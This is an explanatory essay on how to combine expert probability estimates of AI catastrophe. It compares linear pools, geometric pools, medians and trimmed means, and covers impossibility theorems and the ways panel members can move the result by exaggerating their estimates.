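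In the linear pool, changing one member's estimate changes the result by a fifth as much. The member at 0.1% can lower the result by at most 0.02 percentage points, by moving to 0%, while the member at 40% could raise it by 12 points by moving to 100%. The 40% estimate already contributes 8 of the result's 10.52 percentage points. When most estimates are low, the linear pool mainly reflects the few high ones.

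In the geometric pool, the effect of changing one member's estimate depends on the ratio by which their odds change. With five equally weighted members, dividing one member's odds by 1,000 divides the pooled odds by the fifth root of 1,000, or about four. Multiplying that member's odds by 1,000 raises the pooled odds by the same factor, so a very low estimate can move the result as much as a very high one.

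The median doesn't change unless the middle estimate moves or another estimate crosses it. This protects it from outliers, but also means that important changes of opinion may have no effect. If the members at 10% and 40% both became 99% sure of a catastrophe, the median would still be 2%. If instead the member at 2% moved to 10%, the median would jump to 10%, while the linear pool would rise only to 12.1%.

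Real forecasts show the same pattern. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced 163 forecasts of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The next table converts each forecast into a constant annual risk from 2023 to 2100 before pooling, and leaves out seven forecasts of exactly zero. The last column shows the cumulative risk over the 78 years for each pooled annual risk.

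| Rule | Annual risk of AI extinction | Risk over 78 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.120% | 9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric pool | 0.0055% | 0.4% |

The highest annual figure is about 22 times the lowest, although all three come from the same forecasts. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the tournament differed by less, a factor of eight. Individual forecasts for the whole period ranged from about one in 100 billion to 92%. The few very high ones raise the linear pool, and the extremely low ones lower the geometric pool.

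The geometric pool multiplies the forecasts together, so including the seven zeros would have made it zero whatever the other 156 forecasts were. The linear pool would have fallen only from 0.120% to 0.115%. Six of the seven zeros came from superforecasters, some of whom may have meant "too small to bother with". Leaving the zeros out raises the result, and replacing them with a small number makes the result depend on the number chosen. For example, replacing each zero with the lowest of the other forecasts would cut the geometric pool from 0.0055% to 0.0023%.

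A forecast of 100%, by contrast, makes the geometric pool 100%. If one person says zero and another says 100%, the formula is undefined. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) follow a common convention and return 50% in that case. On a panel of five, the other three forecasts would then have no effect on the result.

In a linear pool, nobody can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists as a disadvantage. In a public decision about risk, this looks more like an advantage, because a veto would let one person who was certain that AI is safe reduce the group's estimate of the danger to zero, even if that person was sincere.

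### The dispute between Sevilla and Ord

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, recommends the geometric pool as the default for combining forecasts, partly because of its track record. Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions and found the geometric pool more accurate than the linear pool or the median. It was also the most accurate of the three on about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers are now known, with a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the linear pool. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better.

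Sevilla's other reasons concern information. Suppose an outsider with little knowledge puts an event at 10%, while an insider puts it at 0.1%. If the insider lowered that estimate to 0.01%, the linear pool would stay at about 5%, but the geometric pool would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* makes a similar point about hurricanes. A trusted weather model needs good evidence to give a 0.1% chance of a direct hit, so a 20% forecast from a less informed model should not dominate the combined forecast. Sevilla also values how the geometric pool handles new evidence, which the section on updating below explains.

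Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, objects that the geometric pool can give absurd advice when the probability is used to calculate an expected value, as it often is. In his example, one option is worth 10 for certain, and the other is worth 500 if it succeeds. Two experts put the chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, more than the sure option. The geometric pool is about 1%, which makes the gamble worth only about 5. If the second expert instead says 0.0000001%, the geometric pool falls so far that the gamble looks worse than the sure option even with a prize of 500,000. Ord thinks that if one of two credible experts gives a 10% chance of success, that should be enough to justify taking the gamble.

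The same reasoning applies to losses. Suppose two advisers put the probability that a development would kill 800 million people at 10% and 0.1%. The development would also save 24 million people in expectation. The linear pool implies about 40 million expected deaths, and the geometric pool about 8 million. The linear pool's figure is the average of the 80 million deaths one adviser expects and the 0.8 million the other expects. It always equals the average of the advisers' expected losses when they value the outcomes in the same way and the harm is proportional to the probability.

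Linear pooling fails when the harm isn't proportional to the probability, as another of Ord's examples shows. Two experts put an institution's chance of collapsing each year at 10% and 0.1%, so they expect it to last 10 and 1,000 years respectively. The average of those lifespans is 505 years, but the linear pool of the annual risks implies about 20 years, and the geometric pool about 100. In such cases, Ord would work out the consequences of each estimate first and then combine those consequences.

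This also affects the tournament figures. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of extinction at 3% and another puts it at 0.01%. Over 78 years, these amount to total risks of 91% and 0.8%, which average 46%. Averaging the annual risks first gives 1.5% a year, or 69% over the whole period. The average of the original tournament forecasts must therefore be lower than the 9% in the table. Sevilla accepts that none of the usual rules gives consistent answers when people switch between annual and total risks.

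Sevilla replied to Ord that the linear pool is correct when the estimates rest on mutually exclusive sets of assumptions, one of which must be right. If each expert has already weighed everything, including other people's arguments, Sevilla still prefers the geometric pool. For data with unreliable outliers that can't be removed, Sevilla suggests the median.

Tammet and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by working out when each formula gives exactly the right probability. Suppose a question about "Cambridge" is equally likely to mean the English or the American city, and the probability of a yes is 30% for one and 80% for the other. The right probability is then the average, 55%. The geometric pool is exactly right when both sources repeat the same evidence. It is also right for independent evidence if both sources exaggerate in a particular way, for instance by reporting odds of 16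 to 1 when their evidence supports 4 to 1.

Ord gives an example in which every kind of average fails. Three people each draw one of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and whoever has the king wins. Two of them look at their own cards and privately report a 50% chance that the third person will win. Neither can have the king, since anyone holding it would have said zero, so the third person is certain to win. But any average of 50% and 50% is 50%. No formula that uses only the reported probabilities can always be right, because the right answer also depends on how people arrived at their estimates.

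The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* goes further than Ord and calls the geometric pool senseless even as a quick rule. One of its arguments is that a single unreliable source can move the geometric pool without limit. A reader replied with an example in which nine people correctly say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The linear pool is about one in 100, which would make the ticket an excellent investment. Another reader pointed out that the tenth person might be the only one who had looked up the relevant facts. We can't tell from the probabilities alone whether the tenth person is mistaken or better informed.

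Forecasting AI catastrophe has features of both of Sevilla's situations. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides had heard each other's arguments and had access to the same evidence. Dietrich and List think geometric pooling suits people who interpret shared information differently. But the two sides also had conflicting views of how the world changes. If one of those views is roughly right and nobody knows which, linear pooling makes more sense.

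Equal weights are then a substantial assumption, because they treat the two pictures as equally likely to be right. With equal weights, the two groups' estimates of 20% and 0.12% give a linear pool of about 10%. Someone who thought the skeptics' picture was nine times as likely to be right would get 2.1%.

Recent accuracy tests don't settle which formula is best. Peng and colleagues combined pairs of AI models' forecasts on ForecastBench, an ongoing test with real-world questions, and checked how often a pair did at least as well as the strongest single model in its group. With equal weights, 6.2% of the pairs did so under the linear pool and 4.6% under the geometric pool. With weights fitted to past results, the figures were 28.1% and 7.5%. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), averaging ten forecasts by an AI system gave an error score of 0.1140 and taking their median gave 0.1138, compared with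 0.1182 for a single forecast. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), the median generally did better than the average on groups of thirty forecasts from a forecasting tournament. Combining forecasts helps, and good weights can matter more than the choice of formula.

These tests also reveal little about very low probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.000001. Both are tiny compared with typical averages of around 0.1, so a rule could score well overall and still be badly wrong about whether a rare risk is one in 50 or one in 1,000.

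The choice of scoring rule also tends to favor one formula. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* proves that each standard way of scoring forecasts has a matching way of pooling them. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%. Following one of them at random gives an expected Brier score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Reporting the linear pool, 30%, lowers the score by 0.04 in both cases, and no other report guarantees as large an improvement. Under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes much more heavily, the best report by the same standard is the geometric pool, 25%. Choosing between the scores is partly a judgment about how much the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% chance matters.

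### Pooling several related events

A panel that assesses AI rarely considers only one event. It may also need probabilities for misuse, for loss of control and for either of them happening. A rule works event by event if the group's probability for an event A depends only on the members' probabilities for A. In symbols, there is a function D for each event such that

P(A) = D(P₁(A), P₂(A), …, Pₙ(A))

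A rule preserves unanimous zeros if the group gives zero to any event to which every member gives zero. Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that, when there are at least three possible outcomes, the only rules with both properties are linear pools:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

The weights must be the same for every event.

The proof can be sketched with three of the outcomes, A, B and C, only one of which can happen. If everyone gives C zero probability, the group's probability for "A or C" must equal its probability for A, and if everyone gives A zero, it must equal the group's probability for C. The same function combines members' estimates for "A or C" in both cases, so A and C must share a single function D. The probabilities of two events that can't both happen add up, so D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y), where x and y are the lists of members' estimates for those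 events. The only functions that satisfy this and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums.

With only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the group's two probabilities just have to add up to 100%. With the geometric pool and the median they always do, but with three or more outcomes they can fail to. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three outcomes. Three experts agree that exactly one of them will happen, and each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. If each outcome is pooled separately, linear pooling gives each one 33.3%, which adds up to 100%. Geometric pooling gives each one 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.4%. The median gives each one 25%, which adds up to only 75%.

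The usual repair for the geometric pool is to combine all the outcomes at once and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. In this version, the group's probability for each possible outcome ω is

P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × P₂(ω)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

where c is the number that makes the total 100%. The result for one event then depends on how finely the questionnaire divides up the others. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, show this with two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be light or heavy. When the list of outcomes separates the two kinds of rain, the pooled chance of no rain rises above 50%.

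With geometric pooling, the way a questionnaire divides up outcomes could reverse a decision about AI. Suppose two experts both put the chance of catastrophe at 4%. One attributes 3.6 points to misuse and 0.4 to loss of control, and the other attributes 0.4 to misuse and 3.6 to loss of control. The group is considering a development whose benefits would justify a 3% chance of catastrophe, but no more. If the questionnaire covers only catastrophe as a whole, the geometric pool is 4% and the group refuses the development. If it lists misuse and loss of control separately, the geometric pool gives each 1.2%, for a total of 2.4%, and the group permits the development even though both experts would have refused it. Linear pooling gives 4% with either questionnaire.

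The drawback of this stability is that the weights must be the same for every event, so the group can't give a virologist more weight on pandemics and a computer scientist more weight on AI. If the group adopted the computer scientist's 60% chance that the next global disaster comes from AI and the virologist's 60% chance that it comes from a pandemic, the two probabilities would add up to 120%.

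Dietrich and List also doubt that every event should be treated separately. They see no reason why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on what members say about that combination, and not on what they say about each event individually. But dropping such artificial combinations does little to avoid the theorem, because *Consensus in Motion* (2025) extends a version of it to a large class of question lists that need not contain every combination of events.

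Linear pooling can also make events dependent when every member considers them independent. Suppose one expert thinks that each of two safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, another thinks that each has a 50% chance, and both believe the failures are independent. They put the chance that both safeguards fail at 1% and 25%, which average 13%. But if the group first averages the chances for each safeguard, it gets 30% for each and 9% for both failing. The 13% figure is reasonable if the group is unsure which expert to believe, because one safeguard failing would suggest that the pessimist is also right about the other. Teams that break a risk into factors therefore need to decide whether to pool the factors or the final answers.

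### Pooling and new evidence

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, a person multiplies their current odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A group can update each member's probability and then pool the results, or it can pool first and update the group's probability. Ideally the order would make no difference. In symbols, if F is the pooling rule and a raised L means "after updating on the evidence L", the requirement is

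F(P₁ᴸ, P₂ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ)ᴸ

Suppose two board members put the chance that a new AI system will cause serious harm at 10% and 50%. The system then fails a safety test that a harmful system is four times as likely to fail as a harmless one. The members' probabilities rise to 31% and 80%.

| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 30%, then 63% | 55% |
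| Geometric pool | 25%, then 57% | 57% |

The geometric pool gives the same answer whether people update on the evidence before or after pooling. The evidence multiplies each person's odds by the same number, r, so with n people the pooled odds are multiplied by the nth root of rⁿ, which is r. Dietrich and List point out that other rules also have this property. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a theorem by Albert Madansky showing that, for a linear pool of two people, the order makes no difference only if one person has all the weight, both thought the evidence equally likely beforehand, or both would give the claim the same probability after seeing it.

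Dietrich and List warn that when the order matters, someone who controls a piece of information can influence the group by choosing when to release it. A company could disclose the failed test before or after the panel pools its probabilities, whichever suits it. In Elkin and Pettigrew's legal example, a board is liable for an injury if its collective credence in the harm was above some threshold. If the threshold were 60%, the board in the table would be liable under only one of the two orders of the linear calculation.

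The difference disappears if the group changes the weights when evidence arrives. Elkin and Pettigrew present a result by Howard Raiffa in which each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight multiplied by the probability they had given to the evidence. In the example, the member at 50% thought a failed test about twice as likely as the member at 10% did, so their weights change from 50% each to about 66% and 34%. The weighted average of 80% and 31% is then 63%, the same as when the group pools first. On this view, the order matters under fixed weights because they don't reflect what the evidence shows about who was better informed. Elkin and Pettigrew therefore think that linear pooling's violation of the requirement is not a devastating objection to it.

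Raiffa's rule could change the weights a lot when applied to AI. Experts in the 2022 tournament had given AI's gold-medal result in mathematics a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. If the two groups had started with equal weights, that one result would have raised the experts' weight to 79%, even for the question of extinction. This seems too much, since accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk.

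No rule has all the attractive properties. Elkin and Pettigrew use the two theorems to show that a rule must let one person's opinion decide everything if it works event by event, preserves unanimous opinions and gives the same answer whether updating comes before or after pooling.

### Which conditions matter for a public decision?

For a public decision about AI, consistency across related questions seems more important than getting the same result whether members update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. Officials have to add up and compare risks, and people can't have much confidence in a verdict that would change if the questionnaire split one kind of catastrophe into two. Officials can largely deal with the order of updating and pooling by fixing it in advance. They could set a deadline for evidence, ask every member for a new estimate after it, and then pool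 the estimates. They would still need a way to make companies disclose what they know.

The linear pool also fits decisions that compare expected harms with expected benefits, for the reason Ord gives. Dietrich and List think it can be justified as a fair representation of the members' opinions, but not as the best use of their information. A public body has to care about both fairness and the use of information. Equal weights are easy to defend to the people bound by the decision, although weights based on a good test of accuracy might produce a better estimate.

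The most serious objection to the linear pool is that it gives high estimates too much influence when most others are low. In the example panel, the member at 40% would make the group refuse even if the other four all said zero, because a fifth of 40% is 8%. If that member is poorly informed, the group gives up a real benefit because of one person's mistake. The median avoids this, but it ignores how much is at stake for the members on either side. With a median of 2%, the panel would permit the development even though its members expect, on average, more than three times as many deaths as lives saved.

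A panel can at least check whether the choice of formula affects its decision. With the example estimates, all three formulas lead to permission if the benefit is above 10.5 percentage points and to refusal if it is below 2. Between those values, the decision depends on the formula, so the panel should choose the formula before anyone sees the estimates.

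## Can participants move the result by exaggerating their estimates?

When a panel fixes its formula in advance, members know exactly how the formula will treat their estimates. Under a linear pool, a member who expects the average to be lower than their own estimate can bring it closer by reporting a higher number.

Suppose each side of the adversarial collaboration sent one delegate to a two-person panel, with credences of 0.12% and 20%. If both report honestly, the average is about 10%. If the concerned delegate reports 40% instead, the average rises to about 20%, which is what that delegate believes. The skeptic can lower the average by only 0.06 percentage points, by reporting zero. When estimates are low, there is far more room to exaggerate upward than downward. The concerned delegate may even exaggerate in good faith, sincerely thinking that the group is about to make a fatal mistake.

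### Why payments for accuracy don't solve this

Forecasting tournaments discourage exaggeration by paying for accuracy. Under the Brier score, someone who believes p and reports r expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when r = p, so members minimize their expected penalty by reporting honestly. If the organizers charged $1,000 times the score, a member whose true estimate was 40% but who reported 100% would expect to lose $360 more than by reporting 40%.

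This only works if someone can collect the penalty. Nobody can after an extinction, so only the penalty when humanity survives, (1 − p)r², matters. It is smallest at r = 0 whatever the person believes, so the payments would reward everyone for reporting zero. Money paid after a distant event is also worth too little today. At a 5% discount rate, $1,000 paid in 2100 is worth about $27 in 2026. For these reasons, Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, set payments aside and look for rules that make honest reporting the best strategy without them.

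Even a prompt payment may not outweigh a participant's stake in the decision. In the running example, the member whose estimate is 40% expects a refusal to save a net 296 million lives and is unlikely to give that up for $360. Reciprocal scoring pays out sooner, but it rewards people for predicting others' answers and leaves them free to exaggerate their own.

### What happens when everyone exaggerates?

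*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) analyses what happens when every member can exaggerate. In the model, a society divides one unit of wealth between two possible states of the world. Applied to AI, one share might pay for shelters and medicines that are useful only after a catastrophe, and the other for things that are useful only if there isn't one. The society averages its members' reported probabilities of catastrophe and chooses the best division for that average, q. Everyone has logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth is equally valuable, and a unit costs the same in either state. The best division therefore puts a share q into the catastrophe state.

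A member whose true credence is pᵢ values the result at

Uᵢ(q) = pᵢ ln q + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − q)

This is highest where pᵢ/q = (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − q), so q = pᵢ. Each member therefore wants the group's probability to equal their own. Anyone who thinks the average is too low raises their report until the average matches their view or the report reaches 100%, and anyone who thinks it is too high does the reverse. The process stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no member can do better by changing only their own report.

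In the example panel, the member whose estimate is 40% reports 100%. The other four all want a result below 20%, so their best response is to report zero. The average is then 20%, nearly twice the 10.52% that honest reports would give. Someone who saw only the reports would think that every member was certain, with four expecting safety and one expecting catastrophe.

Chambers and colleagues prove that with n members the equilibrium result is always

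q* = median(p₁, …, pₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n)

The p's are the members' true credences. The other values are "phantoms", which act like the votes of imaginary members. The phantoms are evenly spaced because the average is k/n when k members report 100% and the rest report zero. With five members, they are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The five credences and four phantoms, in order, are 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the middle value is 20%.

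The result is also the highest percentage y such that at least y percent of the members believe y or more. On a panel of five, a result of 20% requires at least one member to believe 20% or more. If all five are below 20%, the result is the highest credence among them. In a small group with low estimates and strategic members, averaging therefore produces the most worried member's estimate rather than a compromise.

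The model makes strong assumptions. Members share the same goals and attitude to risk, so they disagree only about probabilities. They know one another's true beliefs, although the organizers don't, and they learn nothing from the disagreement. The model also assumes that the decision is a matter of degree. Exaggeration can be even more powerful if the panel must either permit or refuse. Suppose the five-member panel refuses whenever the average estimate exceeds 3%. Any one member can then force a refusal by reporting more than 15%, whatever the others report. On a panel of a hundred, four members can force a refusal by reporting 100%, but no small group can force permission in this way.

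Members can still move the result by exaggerating under the geometric pool, even if organizers bar reports of zero, which would act as a veto. Suppose the form accepts anything from 0.01% to 99.99%, and each member again wants the group's figure to match their own. The example panel then ends up at 10%, compared with 2.3% if everyone reports honestly. The member who believes 10% has to report 99.94% to get this result, because three others report the minimum. If the limits are instead 0.0001% and 99.9999%, the result is 5.9%, so whoever sets the limits influences the decision.

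### Moulin's theorem

The median rule gives members no reason to exaggerate. The example panel's median is 2%, so the member at 40% gains nothing by reporting 100%, because 40% is already above the median. Reporting below 2% could only move the result further from 40%. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the members at 0.1% and 0.5%, and the member at 2% already has their preferred result.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed which other rules have this property. An earlier theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite had established that if people may have any preferences at all over three or more options, a strategyproof voting rule must let one person decide everything. Moulin considered only single-peaked preferences, which means that each person has a favorite point on a line and likes results less the further they move from it in either direction. The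 strategyproof rules that treat all n members alike, and never choose a result that everyone would want to change, are then exactly those of the form

result = median(r₁, …, rₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where the r's are the members' reports and the a's are phantom values that the organizers fix beforehand. The phantoms don't create any opportunity to manipulate, because no member can change them.

The formula has the same form as Chambers and colleagues' equilibrium. A panel could therefore ask for honest estimates, add phantoms at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and take the median. It would get the same 20% that strategic members produce under averaging, and it would also learn the members' true estimates.

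In Moulin's theorem, an "honest" report states the result a person wants, which may differ from their credence. Someone who believes that the risk is 0.5% but cares greatly about future generations may want the panel to refuse. If the panel refuses above 3%, this person has a reason to report more than 3% even under the median rule. Financial interests can also give members a reason to report something other than their credence. The median rule removes the incentive to exaggerate the result they want, but their values can still affect what they report.

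Strategyproof rules can also have bad equilibria. If all five members report 90%, the median is 90%, and no member can change it alone, even if all five believe the risk is tiny. Puppe and Rollmann (2021) mention this weakness in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, though people would have little reason to coordinate on a number none of them wants.

### The median's weakness, and how phantoms can correct it

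A more serious problem with the median appears on a second imaginary panel, where three members estimate 0.1% and two estimate 40%. The median is 0.1%, the same as it would be without the two worried members. The mean of all five honest estimates is 16.1%, which implies about 128 million expected deaths, compared with 0.8 million for the median. If the two persuaded one of the others to adopt their estimate, the median would rise to 40%. Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate but creates a strong incentive to pressure whoever is in the middle.

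Organizers can make the rule more cautious or more permissive by placing the phantoms differently. The table shows some options for a panel of five.

| Four phantom values | Effect | Example panel | Three at 0.1%, two at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | Lowest estimate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | Ordinary median | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0%, 5%, 100%, 100% | Median, but two members can raise the result as far as 5% | 5% | 5% |
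| 0%, 100%, 100%, 100% | Second-highest estimate | 10% | 40% |
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | Same as strategic averaging | 20% | 40% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | Highest estimate | 40% | 40% |

All six rules are strategyproof, but their results for the example panel range from 0.1% to 40%, so resistance to exaggeration does little to narrow down the choice of rule. The third row seems the most useful for AI decisions. Two worried members can push the result past a 3% limit, but a single outlier can't, and going above 5% takes a majority. However, someone has to justify the 5%. It is a judgment about how cautious to be, and the organizers should present it as one. Theorems about misreporting don't limit the power of whoever chooses the phantoms.

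### Do trimmed means offer a compromise?

A trimmed mean drops an equal number of the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end of the example panel leaves 0.5%, 2% and 10%, which average 4.2%. The second panel's trimmed mean is 13.4%, so the worried minority still affects the result.

In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) give a theoretical argument for dropping extreme reports. In their model, up to k experts are saboteurs who know the truth, see everyone's reports and can work together. The other experts are equally accurate and honestly report a high or low signal. The organizers want to minimize the most their error could exceed that of someone who knows how all the honest experts' evidence fits together. If error is measured as distance from the truth and the saboteurs are a small enough share of the group, the best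 rule is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest. With squared error, a different formula is best.

That argument depends on the remaining experts being honest. If everyone is strategic, trimming changes less than it appears to. When the member at 40% reports 100%, the organizers discard that report as the highest, so the second-highest report now counts. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, prove that nearly everyone still reports an extreme value unless the organizers trim everything except the median. Their proof uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no group of members could gain by changing their reports together. The result is again a median with phantoms. With five members and one report trimmed at each end, the phantoms are 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% and 100%.

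| Rule | Example panel: honest | Example panel: strategic | Three at 0.1%, two at 40%: honest | Three at 0.1%, two at 40%: strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10.5% | 20% | 16.1% | 40% |
| Trimmed mean | 4.2% | 10% | 13.4% | 33.3% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On the example panel, the member whose estimate is 10% gets exactly that result under trimming by reporting 30%. Three other members report zero and one reports 100%. Trimming removes one of the zeros and the 100%, and the remaining reports of 0%, 0% and 30% average 10%.

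Louis and colleagues also tested the three rules on 135 students in groups of five. Each student had a target between 1 and 100 and earned more the closer the group's result was to it. They could see one another's targets and watch the votes change during each round. Under the plain and trimmed averages, most votes were at the extremes. The results were closer to the equilibrium prediction (on average 4.6 points away under the plain average and 6.3 under the trimmed one) than to what honest votes would have produced (8.5 and 9.4 points away). Trimming made students with extreme targets only slightly more honest. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that trimming raises the average member's payoff but lowers that of the worst-off member.

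People exaggerate less when they can't easily see how to benefit from it. Puppe and Rollmann had groups of five divide a budget among three projects. Under averaging, participants moved to the extremes less when the best strategy was hard to spot than when it was easy. Under an adjusted median rule, nobody managed the complicated misreport that, for some sets of preferences, would have got one participant their ideal budget.

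Evidence from professional judges is more favorable to trimming. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied 29,383 scores in freeski halfpipe, where judges rate each run out of 100. Until the 2018/19 season, officials averaged the scores of five judges. They then moved to six or seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.43 points more than the other judges did in men's events and 0.58 more in women's. Afterwards, they gave them 0.10 points less in men's events and 0.21 more in women's, and the favoritism was no longer statistically significant in most of the analyses.

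Reputation may explain why the judges behaved better than the students. The published results mark the dropped scores, so everyone can see whose judgment was out of line. The larger panels may also have helped, as may the automatic alert for unusual score gaps that officials introduced a season later. An AI panel could also publish each member's estimate and reasons. But a replay can embarrass a judge who overrates a compatriot's run, and nothing comparable exists for a forecast about 2100. Some members may gain standing with their own side by taking an extreme position.

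### Why several questions are harder than one

Everything so far concerns a single number. Panels on AI usually want probabilities for several connected claims, and here Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, prove a negative result. In their terms, a member can manipulate the group's probability for a claim if they disagree with it and could move it toward their own by submitting different probabilities. They show that no rule can satisfy all three of these conditions:

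- No member can ever manipulate the group's probability for any claim.
- If all members have the same probabilities for everything, the group adopts them.
- No single member's probabilities always become the group's.

The theorem applies whenever the panel judges at least two uncertain claims that are not negations of each other, along with every claim that can be formed from them using "and", "or" and "not".

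The proof first shows that if nobody can manipulate a rule, the group's estimate for each event must depend only on the members' estimates for that event. Suppose a member keeps the same estimate for catastrophe but changes their other answers, and the group's estimate for catastrophe moves. If it moves toward the member's estimate, someone with the original beliefs could manipulate the rule by giving the new answers. If it moves away, someone with the new beliefs could manipulate it by giving the original ones. The second condition ensures that the group assigns zero probability to any event that every member assigns zero. By the theorem of Aczél, Wagner and McConway, only linear pools have both properties.

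Dietrich and List show that members can manipulate a linear pool unless one person has all the weight. If nobody can manipulate a rule, a member who changes their estimate to match the result should leave the result unchanged. In the example panel's linear pool, the result drops from 10.52% to 4.6% when the member at 40% moves to 10.52%. A member who really believed 10.52% could therefore report 40% to bring the result back to 10.52%.

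The median fails for a different reason. Suppose three experts estimate the risk of catastrophe from two separate causes, misuse and loss of control. The first gives misuse 10% and loss of control zero, the second gives the reverse, and the third gives zero to both. The median is zero for each cause but 10% for a catastrophe from either one, which is incoherent. If the panel repairs this by adding the medians for the two causes, its total is zero. The first expert, who believes the total is 10%, can then falsely report 10% for loss of control as well, which raises both the median for that cause and the total to 10%.

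Exaggeration can also leave everyone worse off when there are several outcomes. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, two people with the same goals face three possible outcomes, say a cyberattack, a pandemic and a war, and must divide a budget for protecting against them. One thinks a cyberattack and a pandemic are equally likely and rules out war, while the other thinks a pandemic and a war are equally likely and rules out a cyberattack. If both are honest, the linear pool gives 25% to the cyberattack, 50% to the pandemic and 25% to the war. Each can gain by reporting two-thirds for the threat that only they believe in and one-third for the pandemic, because the other person will support the pandemic anyway. If both do this, each threat gets one-third, which both consider worse than the honest division.

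Dietrich and List's theorem concerns opportunities for manipulation, which they point out people won't always use. A manipulator has to know roughly what others will report, work out how to respond and be willing to mislead colleagues. Some people also value giving an honest answer for its own sake. This offers some reassurance about a large survey that binds nobody, but less about a small panel whose verdict decides whether a company may release a product. The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol also show members the first round of estimates before they revise their own, which gives a manipulator the information they need about what others will report.

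They also describe a partial solution, in which the panel picks a few basic claims, takes the median estimate for each, and calculates everything else from those medians. Nobody can then manipulate the results for the basic claims, but they can still manipulate the calculated ones. The calculation also assumes that the basic claims are independent, which is hard to defend for AI because rapid progress seems to make several kinds of harm more likely at once.

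### Ordered scales of harm

Laraki and Varloot found a better solution for outcomes that have a natural order, such as the strength of an earthquake or the number of people a disaster kills. The panel uses a median with phantoms to pool the probability of reaching each threshold, rather than the probability of each level. It then subtracts the results at neighbouring thresholds to get the probability of the level between them. The results can't contradict each other, because everyone gives a disaster that kills at least a million people at least as high a probability as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Whichever threshold the decision depends on, nobody can bring its pooled probability closer to their own view by misreporting.

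The next table adds invented estimates for a smaller disaster to the example panel's credences. "In between" means a disaster that kills at least a million people but less than a tenth of humanity.

| | At least a million deaths | A tenth of humanity | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' credences | 1%, 2%, 5%, 15%, 60% | 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 40% | 0.9%, 1.5%, 3%, 5%, 20% |
| Ordinary median at each threshold | 5% | 2% | 3% |
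| Phantoms at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Both versions have drawbacks. The ordinary median uses the middle member's estimate at every level, so if members keep the same order from least to most worried along the whole scale, the result is always one person's estimate. The evenly spaced phantoms give some weight to the most worried member, but the group ends up giving zero probability to a medium-sized disaster that every member considers possible. Laraki and Varloot prove that on a continuous scale, no rule of this kind that respects unanimous opinions can always give some probability to every outcome that some expert thinks possible.

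The protection also covers only thresholds. A member who cares about the "in between" figure, perhaps because it determines the budget for emergency medicine, may still gain by misreporting. Laraki and Varloot show that with four or more levels, only a rule that lets one member dictate the result can respect unanimous certainty and resist misreporting both by members who compare results threshold by threshold and by members who compare them level by level.

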